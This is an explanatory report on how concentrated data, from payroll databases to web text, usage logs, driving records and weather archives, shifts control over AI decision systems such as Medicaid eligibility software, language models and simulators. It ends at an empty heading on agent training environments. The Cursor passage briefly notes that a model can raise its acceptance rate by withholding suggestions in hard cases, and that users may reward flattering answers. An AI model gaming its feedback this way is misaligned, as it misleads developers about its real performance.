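# Concentrated data and control over AI decision systems

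## Basic ideas about data, decision systems and authority

A decision system is software that turns data into a score, a recommendation or an action in individual cases. Banks use such systems to grade loan applicants, and public agencies use them to work out who qualifies for health coverage or food aid. Some apply fixed rules and others use statistical models trained on past cases, but both kinds depend on records. Data concentration means that a few holders have most of the data needed for a task, and others cannot easily obtain or replace it. Critics argue that control over everyday decisions then gradually moves from the officials who are legally responsible to whoever holds the data and runs the software. Sceptics answer that data sellers are ordinary suppliers, and often weak ones.

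### A benefits claim in five steps

Dana is an imaginary home-care worker in a US state. She has Medicaid, the public health coverage for people with low incomes or disabilities, and in April 2027 the state reviews whether she can keep it. She faces a realistic difficulty, adapted from a scenario in *Got Your (Work) Number* (Hartly, 2025), a National Health Law Program guide to the records that states consult. A 2025 federal law requires states that expanded Medicaid to impose, by January 1, 2027, a work requirement on the people the expansion covers, and to check compliance at least twice a year. Dana has to show 80 hours of work a month. In March she worked 84 hours, 24 of them in the last week.

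Dana's employer keeps her timesheets and passes payroll data to The Work Number, a commercial database owned by the credit-reporting company Equifax. The database is a data resource, meaning a body of records that someone can grant or refuse access to. The state has its own data resource, the wage reports that employers must file every quarter. At annual renewals, according to Hartly's survey of state plans, 42 states check such wage files, 39 check The Work Number and 27 check federal tax data. None of these sources is updated in real time. Tax data can lag by 18 months, and The Work Number can run two to four weeks behind because it updates only when an employer posts its payroll. So when the state pulls Dana's report on April 2, it finds 60 hours. The other 24 will arrive with the mid-April payroll. Nobody has made a mistake yet, and only the employer or Equifax can change the entry.

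A contractor's software then matches the payroll report to the state's wage file and to Dana's case file, using her name, date of birth and Social Security number. Matching entries about the same person or firm across separate databases is called record linkage. The linked records, with any live feeds and simulators, form a data environment, the setting in which developers train an AI system and agencies use it. Dana's state has a model trained on past cases, which predicts a 30 percent chance that she met the requirement. The figure is low because an engineer let the software count hours as not worked when their records have not arrived. The contractor can change that setting and the state can order the change, but Dana does not know that anyone chose it. *Democrats Demand Tougher Standards for Companies Running Medicaid Systems* (Liss and Pradhan, 2026) reports that most states rely on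 contractors for their Medicaid eligibility systems, while a handful run their own.

The software then shows a caseworker that Dana's hours are not verified and recommends sending a notice. The caseworker can accept or change the recommendation, and this step is called human review. The state agency has formal authority, which is the legal or contractual right to decide whether Dana keeps her coverage. Operational authority is the power to settle what actually happens in a case, regardless of who has the formal right. Economists call it real authority and have a formal model of it. Suppose caseworkers in Dana's state accept 97 of every 100 recommendations. Whether they still hold operational authority depends on whether they would catch a wrong recommendation. The acceptance rate alone does not show this, because a careful reviewer with a very accurate system would accept about as many. Dana's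 caseworker sees the total of 60 hours but no payroll dates, has a few minutes for the file, and accepts. In effect, an engineer settled the matter months earlier, probably without thinking of it as a decision about anyone's health coverage.

The action is a letter giving Dana 30 calendar days to show that she worked the hours or that the requirement does not apply to her. The most useful data at this point are the pay slips in her kitchen drawer. If she sends them in time, she keeps her coverage. If the letter goes to an old address, her coverage ends even though nobody concluded that she had worked too little. Something like this happened on a large scale in Arkansas, which tried a work requirement in 2018. In under a year, 18,000 people lost coverage, according to a letter to Equifax from the US senators Warren and Wyden (2026), which Bernie Sanders also signed. Hartly attributes the vast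 majority of losses in the first seven months to administrative problems, such as people failing to create the online account they needed to report their hours. Both documents come from critics of work requirements, and neither separates the harm caused by bad data from the harm caused by a bad website.

Dana appeals. A hearing officer can restore her coverage if someone produces the evidence, but the agency has a copy of the payroll report, the contractor has the software and its logs, and Equifax has the underlying feed. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, a review of AI and fundamental rights in the European Union, argues that a person in this position needs an identifiable human decision-maker, intelligible reasons, the relevant evidence and an effective channel of appeal. Even with all of these, Dana could win only her own case, because the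 hearing officer in this invented state has no power over the software, which will treat the next claimant with the same payday the same way.

Marie Noon, who has a rare inflammatory disease and takes eight medications a day, applied for Medicaid in Michigan in 2025 after losing private insurance, and the state wrongly denied her. She paid hundreds of dollars for her medicines before a lawyer helped her overturn the denial on appeal. The lawyer traced the denial to an IT error, according to *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026). The consulting firm Deloitte has operated Michigan's eligibility system since 2006 under contracts worth roughly $768 million, and at least 25 states have hired it to build or run similar systems. Michigan had formal authority throughout, but the software decided Noon's case until the denial was overturned.

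Public oversight is the ability of courts, legislatures, regulators, auditors, journalists and affected people to see, question and reverse decisions. American Medicaid has such oversight, but it is slow. Reporters exposed the errors in Deloitte's systems, and three Democratic senators spent a year on an inquiry before they called for tougher federal standards in October 2026. Liss and Pradhan (2024) reported in *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* that repairs can take years even after someone has found the fault, while claimants wait and risk losing benefits. Some basic facts are also hard to learn from outside. Warren and Wyden had to ask Equifax whether its contracts impose any penalty when its wrong data causes someone to lose benefits.

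### Measuring data concentration

Economists calculate a firm's market share by dividing its sales by total sales in the market. They also commonly use the markup, which compares a product's price with the cost of making one more unit. Neither measure works well for data. Data are nonrival, meaning that many people can use them at once without using them up, so an extra copy costs next to nothing. The markup on most data products is therefore infinite for strong and weak sellers alike, as Liu, Ma and Veldkamp (2025) point out in *Data sales and data dilution*. Every seller also has a monopoly over its own dataset.

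Liu and colleagues study how sellers charge for data. In their model, a firm pays less for data if the seller may later offer the same data to its rivals. The seller cannot credibly promise not to, since it could add a little noise, rename the file and sell it again. Even a monopolist then earns little, because it competes with its own future sales. A subscription restores its power, since the buyer must keep paying for access. Of more than 3,000 products on Datarade, an online data marketplace, 64 percent were available for a one-time fee and over 80 percent by subscription, with many offered both ways. The researchers infer that at least half of the providers can extract significant profit from their position. They still want competition authorities to lean towards restraint, because a seller with no prospect of profit has no reason to invest in good data.

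Their reasoning applies poorly to Dana's case. In the model, prices stay low because a manufacturer has reason to mind when a rival buys the same data. That pressure is mostly absent for a Medicaid agency, which loses nothing when a bank or another state looks up the same payroll record. Equifax also charges per query, and the agency never owns the data it pays for.

For a decision system, the more useful questions are how many records a holder has, whether anyone else can supply them, how recent they are, and how easily they link to other records. The number of records is the easiest of these to measure and to misread. The Work Number covers at least 99 million workers, according to the news site Common Dreams, and Equifax (2025) reports that more than 4.4 million employers contribute to it. State wage files are more complete, because virtually all employers must report to them, but they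 lack detail. A quarterly wage total cannot show whether Dana worked 80 hours in March. Gig workers, who are not legally employees, will often be missing from both.

According to the LPE Project's critical essay *The Means Testing Industrial Complex*, Equifax buys exclusive rights to payroll data through contracts with employers and payroll companies, then sells the data many times over; separate government agencies may pay half a dozen times for the same fact about the same person. Prices give some hint of the resulting power. According to Warren and Wyden, the price per query rose over four years by 126 percent in Colorado and 69 percent in Connecticut. Fideres, an economic consultancy, calculates in *Bad Credit* that average fees are 51 percent higher in states where Equifax has no competitor. That comparison calls for some caution because states without a rival supplier may differ in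 other ways, such as size, and Fideres is urging state attorneys general to consider legal action.

Fresh data matters more for some questions than for others. *Time Dependency, Data Flow* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2022) measured how quickly text from different Reddit forums lost its value for predicting conversations, and found that the rate varied by topic. Where data loses value quickly, a continuous flow is worth more than a fixed stock, and a firm would gain little by buying a rival's old archive. Linking records can make each one more informative. The sales page for Equifax's *Eligibility Suite* offers benefits agencies payroll, bank-deposit, incarceration and address records through one hub. An address that looks ordinary by itself can lead to a claim being ended once the software compares it with a payroll entry from another state.

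Because of these features, two holders with the same number of records can differ widely. Suppose A and B each have 1,000 payroll records on benefit claimants, and an agency wants to know how many cases it could not verify from records if one of them refused access.

| | Holder A | Holder B |
|---|---|---|
| Records held | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fresh enough for a monthly check | 40% | 90% |
| Of those, the agency can link to a claimant | 50% | 90% |
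| Of those, no one else can supply | 10% | 80% |
| Records the agency could not replace | 20 | 648 |

A and B each have half the market by volume, but a refusal by B would do about 32 times as much harm as one by A. The figures also depend on the task. Old records are fresh enough for a test of last year's income, so A's figure rises to 50 and B's to 720. Policy can change the figures too. If the state collected its own pay-period data for three-quarters of B's 648 irreplaceable records, B's figure for the monthly check would fall to 162, even though B had lost no records. The agency can also ask the claimant. Hartly notes that states may accept a person's own word that an exemption applies, and in those cases no database is indispensable.

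### Two questions and Kasy's thesis

A data holder like B can charge a high price or refuse access, but that is not yet control over decisions. It remains to be established whether concentrated data produces better or exclusive decision systems, and whether such systems move operational authority beyond public oversight.

These questions can have different answers for the same system. A firm might have data that nobody else can get but gain little accuracy from it if the returns to more data shrink quickly. A system that works badly can still determine what happens to people, as in the Michigan case. For the question about oversight, Marciniak offers a usable test: the risk is greatest when a service is important to social or economic life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and effective review is unavailable. Marciniak adds that a state may keep its formal authority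 but lack the technical capacity to check the systems it uses. The article is a narrative review, so it can show that this is plausible but not how common it is.

In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026), a brief that builds on his book *The Means of Prediction*, the economist Maximilian Kasy defines AI as the construction of systems that take in data and choose actions to maximise a measurable objective. Most of these systems work by prediction, which needs data, computing power, expertise and energy. Kasy argues that whoever controls those inputs chooses what AI optimises for. On this view, most controversies over AI are disagreements between people about the objective. For example, an employer and job applicants may disagree about software that screens out applicants who might join a union, even if it works exactly as intended, because they want different things.

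Kasy (2025), in an August draft of *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, also argues that giving individuals rights over their own data will not shift control. One example is a health insurer that learns to predict a disease from publicly available traits. In the simplest version, the insurer predicts the outcome Y as X·β, where X is a person's traits and β is the weights on them. It can estimate β well without revealing whether any particular person was in the data, so each person has little reason to refuse to take part. Once it has β, it can turn away everyone with the disease, including people who never shared anything. Dana is in a similar position, because the model would have been almost the same if she had withheld her own past records.

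Kasy compares the present with the enclosure movement, which turned common land into private property. He argues that AI firms are taking control of writing, personal information and digital traces that people produced for other purposes, without an ordinary sale. In a review of Kasy's book, Autor (2026), an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, finds this a persuasive answer to the objection that customers discipline firms and that ordinary consumer products need no political theory. Autor grants that the data are still online for anyone to use, but thinks this means little in practice once machines trained on the material threaten to displace the people who made it. He also notes that Kasy does not fully settle whether the argument concerns AI in particular or concentrated corporate power in general.

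Kasy's claim still needs testing, and the benefits example already casts some doubt on it. Congress chose the work requirement, not Equifax or a software contractor. Control of the payroll data gave Equifax leverage over price, and control of the software gave Dana's imaginary contractor a say in how to treat missing hours. That influence is real, but much less than choosing the goal. According to Marie Noon's lawyer, her denial was simply a malfunction, a kind of failure that Kasy treats as secondary. Tao (2026), in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, makes the related point that knowing what a system is supposed to maximise is not enough to predict what it will do, because a trained model may rely on hidden proxies or chance correlations. Tao adds that the framework suits systems that predict outcomes within a defined decision better than those that generate text or act on their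 own.

The thesis would gain support from cases where an AI system's objective changed because control of its data or computing power passed to someone else. Cases where a legislature, a court or a paying customer set the objective, and the firm with the data and computers complied, would weaken it.

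## The text and usage data behind language models

Dana's payroll record shows only how many hours she worked. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding agents such as Claude Code, must handle almost anything a person can put into words, so its developers need much broader data. Much of that data is on the open web, where anyone can copy it, but some is available to only one company. Whether data concentration gives a few firms better language models than anyone else can build depends largely on how much the exclusive data adds to the public data.

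### What enters a model at each stage

Developers start with pretraining, in which they split a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model guess each token from the ones before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make its next guesses slightly better. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the South Korean company SK Telecom pretrained a model on about 8.2 trillion tokens of web pages, code, scientific text, books and synthetic data (text that a model or simulator produces).

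Much of this text is easy to get. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another recent model, trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, roughly 70 percent of which came from datasets that the chipmaker Nvidia has released publicly. Most developers also rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the archive grows by 3 to 5 billion pages a month. A newcomer with enough computing power can therefore pretrain a model without a private collection of text.

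A pretrained model can continue a passage but is poor at following instructions. To teach it, developers pay people to write good answers and rate competing ones. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 13,000 public documents to map business relationships, lists Scale AI, a data-labeling company, as a supplier to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Competitors can thus share a supplier, though the arrangement may end if one of them buys a stake in it, as Meta did with Scale AI in June 2025 for about $14 billion. The map is a poor measure of how concentrated this market is, because the search started with 36 large model providers and does not cover private contracts.

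Once a model is in service, its developer can record what people ask, which answers they correct and which they keep. The model can also search the web or a customer's files while answering and add relevant passages to its input. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the developer needs access to the source again for each new question. The source's owner is then in much the same position as the data sellers who charge by subscription in Liu and colleagues' model.

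In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) sorts the inputs to AI by who controls them. First-party data come from a firm's own operations and its users. Third-party proprietary data belong to someone else and are obtained through a licence or partnership. External public content is whatever developers can scrape from the web or download from open archives, and it may still be under copyright. The last category is synthetic data. Commissioned answers and ratings fit this scheme least well, because an outside firm makes them to order for one developer.

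| Stage | Typical material | Category | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, code, books | Mostly external public content, with licensed and synthetic text | Anyone with enough computing power, subject to blocking and copyright |
| Human examples and ratings | Commissioned answers, rankings | Between first-party and third-party | Anyone who can pay for the work |
| Records of use | Questions, corrections, accepted code | First-party | The firm that runs the product |
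| Documents fetched while answering | Search results, news, customer files | External public or third-party | Firms with a search index, a licence or the customer's permission |

Radsch, who directs the Center for Journalism at the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute, argues that the layers reinforce one another. A firm with popular products collects usage data, earns the money to license other people's data, and can generate better synthetic data because its models are already good. Radsch offers a framework with examples but does not measure how much any layer adds to a model's performance. Other researchers have tried to measure this for pretraining text.

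### How much more text improves a model

In 2022 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, summarised the results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training text. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

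The team put b at about 0.28. Ten times the text divides the data term by 10^0.28, or about 1.9, which leaves 52 percent of it. A hundred times the text leaves about 28 percent, so adding text keeps helping, but with diminishing returns. The team also concluded that a developer with more computing power should increase model size and text in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat the earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters, less than a quarter of the text and the same computing budget.

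The formula's shape has held up better than its constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponent is 0.37, so using ten times as much text reduces the data term to 43 percent of its previous value. The original constants implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, but the DeepMind team had used 20 for Chinchilla, a choice its other two methods supported. The corrected constants imply about 20, which resolves the discrepancy.

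With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 1.97, of which the data term contributes only 0.075. Ten times the text would lower the total by about 2 percent. Differences this small can matter to users. The same formula predicts a loss only about 1 percent lower for Chinchilla than for Gopher, yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. If one firm has twice as much text as a rival and both train models of Chinchilla's size, the rival could cancel the advantage by roughly doubling the size of its model. Over this range, computing power can substitute for text, so a lead in text protects a firm only from rivals that cannot afford the computing.

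That calculation assumes that every token is new to the model, and developers increasingly have more computing power than fresh text. One remedy is to train on the same text several times, and another is to have a model paraphrase it. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, revise the formula to allow for both:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(D + ηD′)^b

D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens, and η is the value of one such token relative to a fresh one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that η falls as D′ grows, so the total benefit levels off, and it does so sooner for larger models. With their constants, a model of 600 million parameters that has 20 fresh tokens per parameter can gain at most the equivalent of four more fresh corpora from repetition, however long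 the developer trains it. For a model of 70 billion parameters, the limit is about 0.6 of a corpus, but this figure is an extrapolation to a model more than a hundred times larger than any they trained. Their data exponent, 0.435, is higher than the earlier ones, which makes fresh text more valuable still. Ten times as much fresh text reduces the data term to 37 percent of its previous value.

Repeating data can even do harm by causing overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for overfitting and finds that, past some point, a developer does better to use computing power on a larger model than on another pass through the same data. Strong weight decay, a technique that keeps parameters small, reduced the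 penalty by about 70 percent.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a more optimistic result. It combines repetition, stronger regularisation (such as weight decay), larger models and the pooled predictions of several models, and estimates that this combination could match its baseline with 5.17 times less data. The experiment used 200 million tokens, and the paper predicts that the saving will persist with more. Qin and colleagues expect substitutes for fresh text to weaken as models grow, but they tested only repetition and paraphrase, so both findings could be right. Both studies used far fewer than the 12.5 trillion tokens behind Motif 3. If substitutes do weaken with scale, the largest developers will need fresh text most, and its owners will be able to charge them more.

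### How much human text is left

The most widely used estimate of how much text is on the public web comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later updated), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues took Google's search index as a stand-in for the public web. They multiplied about 250 billion pages by 7,000 bytes of text per page and converted the result to tokens at roughly four bytes each. After allowing for uncertainty in each figure, they estimated 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl alone holds about 130 trillion.

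Much of that is unsuitable for training. The researchers assume that developers can use only 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text without hurting performance, and that training on the remainder more than once can stretch it up to fivefold. A June 2024 summary of the update, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, puts the usable stock at around 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If past trends continue, the largest training sets would reach the size of the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. The AI Index Report 2026 still cites that range, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*.

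Motif 3's training set is about 4 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate of available text, which is 300 trillion tokens, but training sets have grown about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, one of Motif 3's size would reach 300 trillion tokens in under four years. The estimate already includes the benefit of repeating text during training, which Qin and colleagues expect to be small for large models.

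Newer web pages are less likely to contain only human writing. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with under 5 in the two years before. The 24 percent includes pages that people wrote and then polished with AI, so it overstates the loss of human writing.

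The spread of AI text also affects who holds the best training material. The share of AI text was 11.6 percent on the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia, Harvard and the Financial Times, and 27.5 percent on the least connected, which mostly belong to small businesses, local groups and individuals. Developers looking for recent human text will tend to find it on established sites, which are better able than small ones to block crawlers or negotiate a price.

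### Blocking, licences and copyright

Epoch AI's estimate covers text that a search engine can find, whether or not the owner permits its use for AI. Permission is becoming harder to get. Radsch reports that Cloudflare, which carries about 20 percent of web traffic, now blocks AI crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) by default. A site loses little by blocking an unknown start-up's crawler, but Radsch argues that publishers cannot keep their pages out of Google's AI-written search summaries without endangering their place in the search results. By the end of 2025, these summaries appeared in more than 60 percent of Google searches, and in many countries Google handles upwards of 85 percent of general searches. Default blocking may therefore protect publishers from small developers while leaving Google with most of its supply of text.

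Other owners sell access to their data. According to Radsch, Reddit made $60 million deals with both Google and OpenAI for a regular supply of new posts, then blocked other search engines from indexing its site. Valavi and colleagues found that Reddit text becomes less useful as it ages, so a buyer that already has an old copy may still pay for new posts.

Exclusive licensing deals would concentrate data most directly, but Radsch finds them extraordinarily rare in the public record and accepts that non-exclusive licences are unlikely to decide which developers win. Non-exclusive deals still raise concerns. A developer may pay a publisher partly in AI credits or cloud services, which makes it harder for the publisher to switch, and confidentiality clauses prevent publishers from comparing prices. Small developers may lack the money or standing to get a deal at all.

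Courts have only partly settled when developers need permission to train AI on copyrighted work. In 2025, three US trial judges considered whether such training is fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without a licence. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the judge rejected that defence for a start-up that had used a competitor's legal summaries to build a rival search tool. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup accepted it for training on books and for scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but not for keeping pirated copies in a permanent library. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, but he added that authors with better evidence would often win.

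Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and the court gave preliminary approval in September 2025. The settlement covers past copying but does not license future training. If Alsup's reasoning prevails, a newcomer can buy a second-hand book, scan it and train on it. But if more judges share Chhabria's concern about the market, developers may need licences from thousands of rights holders, which would favour rich firms.

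Uncertainty about copyright also favours rich firms. Microsoft and Google have promised to protect business customers of their generative AI products against copyright claims, and Radsch points out that smaller developers usually cannot afford to take on that risk. Their safest alternative is text in the public domain or under an open licence. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* describes the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of such text, and a multilingual collection of 2 trillion tokens with no proprietary data. The multilingual collection is about a sixth the size of Motif 3's training set.

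### What developers gain from records of use

Rivals can crawl the same web pages but cannot see what another company's customers type. Radsch therefore treats this first-party data as the basis of the other advantages. Google has 15 products with more than 500 million users each. Microsoft has drawn on LinkedIn and on GitHub, a vast repository of computer code. X has passed its users' posts to xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. Google has trained models on YouTube videos while telling other companies that doing so would break YouTube's terms.

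Conversations with a chatbot show what people ask for, including odd requests that a paid writer might never think of. They are weaker evidence of which answers were good, since a user who leaves may be satisfied or may have given up, and users may give a thumbs-up to an answer that flatters them. Coding agents produce clearer signals, because the software can log whether the program ran, whether it passed its tests and whether the programmer kept the change. A long session also records the steps between a vague request and a working result, which finished code on the web seldom shows.

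Anysphere, the company behind the code editor Cursor, reported in September 2025 that it had used such signals directly to train one of its models. The model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Anysphere rewarded it for suggestions that programmers accepted and penalised it for those they rejected. The retrained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. These are the company's own figures, and a model can raise its acceptance rate by making no suggestion in hard cases. Even so, Anysphere used its customers' reactions to change its product measurably, and a competitor without those customers could not have repeated the experiment in the same way.

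Partial substitutes exist. SK Telecom sharply increased the share of software-engineering data, including records of models using tools, in A.X K2's pretraining mix, and its data pipeline generates some synthetic records of multi-step tasks. Radsch also acknowledges an argument in other research that developers can replace many proprietary sources with others. Radsch thinks dominance is more likely when a product learns both from all its users and about each of them. A team would find it hard to leave a coding agent that has improved through millions of sessions and also remembers the team's habits.

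Companies' terms limit which user data they may keep and train on. Under the consumer terms that Anthropic introduced in autumn 2025, it can train on chats and coding sessions from free and individual paid accounts unless the user turns the setting off. It can keep that data for up to five years, compared with 30 days for users who refuse. The change did not apply to business customers or to developers who connect their own software to the model. OpenAI also trains on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, but uses business data only if the customer agrees. Many of the most instructive coding sessions probably take place inside companies, so an AI developer may be able to train on much less data than its total traffic suggests.

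The companies write these terms and can change them. Radsch reports that most large platforms gave themselves permission to train on users' material without explicitly telling them, and that Meta let Europeans opt out only after a backlash and lawsuits.

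## Simulators and the records they are built from

A record of a chat, a coding session or a drive shows what followed the action someone took, but not what would have followed a different one. Developers need to know both to improve a system that acts. Trying every alternative on real customers or in real traffic would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so developers use the records to build a simulator, which is software that predicts how a situation will change after a given action. The system then practises in the simulator.

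### From records to practice

Take a car that has to learn when to brake. Engineers first fit a model of how the world responds:

s′ = f(s, a)

Here, s is the current situation (the car's speed and its distance from an obstacle), a is the action, and s′ is the situation a moment later. The engineers estimate the rule f from past drives. The driving software then acts in the simulator many thousands of times. A scoring rule rewards smooth stops and penalises collisions, and an algorithm adjusts the software so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Finally, the engineers try the adjusted software on a real road.

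Suppose all the past drives took place on dry roads, where the car can slow by 8 metres per second every second. Stopping from speed v with deceleration d takes a distance of v²/2d, so a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) needs about 14 metres. Software trained in this simulator might learn to brake 16 metres from an obstacle, and it would never crash there. On a wet road, with a deceleration of 5, the car needs 22.5 metres and would hit the obstacle at about 29 km/h. A few measurements on wet asphalt would reveal the problem, but a billion more simulated stops would not, because they would all use the dry-road figure.

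Training tends to widen this gap between simulation and reality. The algorithm favours whatever scores well, including actions that score well only because the simulator is wrong about them. As the software improves, it also enters situations that the old records do not cover. If earlier drivers always braked 40 metres away, the logs contain no hard stops, so f is a guess for the hard stops that the new software will try. Each new version therefore needs fresh field data, which a firm with vehicles already on the road can collect.

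### Waymo's driving logs

Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported in February that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver and that its software had driven billions more in simulation. Its newest simulator, the Waymo World Model, can start from a recorded drive and let engineers change it, for example to test whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it actually gave way. Methods that only reconstruct a recorded scene break down when the new route strays too far from the original, because no camera captured the view from there. Waymo's simulator generates the missing view. Engineers can also set the road layout, traffic signals and behaviour of other road users, or type a request for a flood or an elephant.

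A generated street can look realistic even when its pedestrians don't behave like real ones. Waymo's announcement includes many striking examples but no measure of how closely simulated road users match real ones. Rivals can't check this themselves because they don't have access to the necessary logs.

According to Waymo, most companies in the industry train their simulators from scratch on road data they collected themselves. Waymo instead started with Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. It then trained the model further to imitate the output of its own lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The simulator can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into simulations. General video can apparently replace some driving logs, which should help companies with small fleets. But Genie 3 comes from Waymo's sister company, and the simulator's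 lidar output is specific to Waymo's hardware.

Outsiders can check the results on the road more easily than the simulator. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent. Its figures imply about 3 crashes with serious injuries or worse, instead of 58. Waymo made these comparisons itself, but IIHS, a US safety institute funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, which covered about 50 million driverless miles from an earlier period. The institute examined 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles but could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because it could get no mileage figures for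 the others.

Three serious crashes in 270 million miles are far too few to learn from, so even Waymo has to simulate most of the dangerous situations it wants its software to handle. A newcomer with one or two million miles also has too few examples of much more common events, such as near misses and badly marked junctions, and has to simulate those too.

### Public weather records

Weather forecasters share a much better record. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental organisation, reruns a modern weather model over past decades and keeps correcting it with old measurements from ground stations, balloons, ships and satellites. The result is called a reanalysis. The centre's current one, ERA5, estimates the state of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940, including over oceans where nobody was measuring, and anyone can download it.

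Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and on IBTrACS, a public archive of nearly 5,000 observed storms. The developers first trained it on the ERA5 atmospheric dataset alone, then added the storm records, and finished with the kind of atmospheric snapshots used to start live forecasts. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as other models' two-day forecasts. It can produce a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one of Google's AI chips. Google now runs 1,000 different forecasts for each storm, so that forecasters can see how many show hurricane winds in a particular place.

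The storm archive matters because ERA5 averages conditions over cells about 30 kilometres wide, which blurs the narrow ring where a hurricane's winds are strongest. A model trained only on these averages will tend to make storms too weak. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), researchers at the European centre, write in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that AI weather models persistently underestimate storm strength. The centre's own AI model did worse on intensity in 2025 than a simple forecast from past averages, according to the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry (2026) in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. The August correction cut that error to a third in tests on 2025 storms, but it does not yet cover ensembles, the sets of many parallel forecasts that professionals rely on most.

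Lowry reports that through September 6, 2026, Google's model beat the official track forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center by as much as 30 percent at five days. Its intensity forecasts only matched the center's, and a blend of several models, continually corrected for their biases, did best. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) ranks Google's model first for Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October. The AI ensembles of the European centre and the US weather service come next, and the older physics-based ensembles are a distant last. Three days ahead, Google's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the physics-based ensembles put landfall at least a day too late and too far west.

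Isaias was only one storm, and the people who scored the forecasts are not entirely independent. The season's figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane center, and the Isaias ranking comes from HurriLab, a company founded by Wallace Hogsett. Google DeepMind lists both names among the co-authors of its paper on the model. But the positions of past storms are public, so anyone can recalculate the scores. *TCBench*, by Gomez, McGraw and colleagues, provides an open test based on the IBTrACS archive that compares physics-based models with AI models, including the European centre's and Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei. Outsiders cannot run a comparable test on Waymo's simulator.

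A US company, a Chinese company, a European intergovernmental body and a US agency have built serious AI weather models using public records. Google's lead probably owes more to computing power, engineering skill and help from the hurricane center's forecasters than to exclusive data. In August Google released the trained model for anyone to use or adapt. Governments paid for most of the underlying measurements, and whether they should do the same in other fields is a question for public data policy.

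Weather is an unusually favourable case, however. Forecasting a storm does not change its course, so a newcomer can learn from old records without acting, and every new storm provides a free public test. A car, by contrast, changes what the drivers around it do. If Waymo published its logs, they would probably help a rival less than ERA5 helps a weather laboratory. The rival's car would have different sensors and brake at different moments, so the rival would still need its own fleet.

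So far, the public body still makes the decision, even with better predictions. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the hurricane center began using Google's model in its official forecasts in 2025. Its forecasters still choose what to issue, and they deliberately give up some accuracy to keep forecasts steady, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that swings every six hours. For Hurricane Lowell in September, Google's model had the smallest errors, but its forecasts at first shifted far more than the official one.

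### Training environments for office and coding agents

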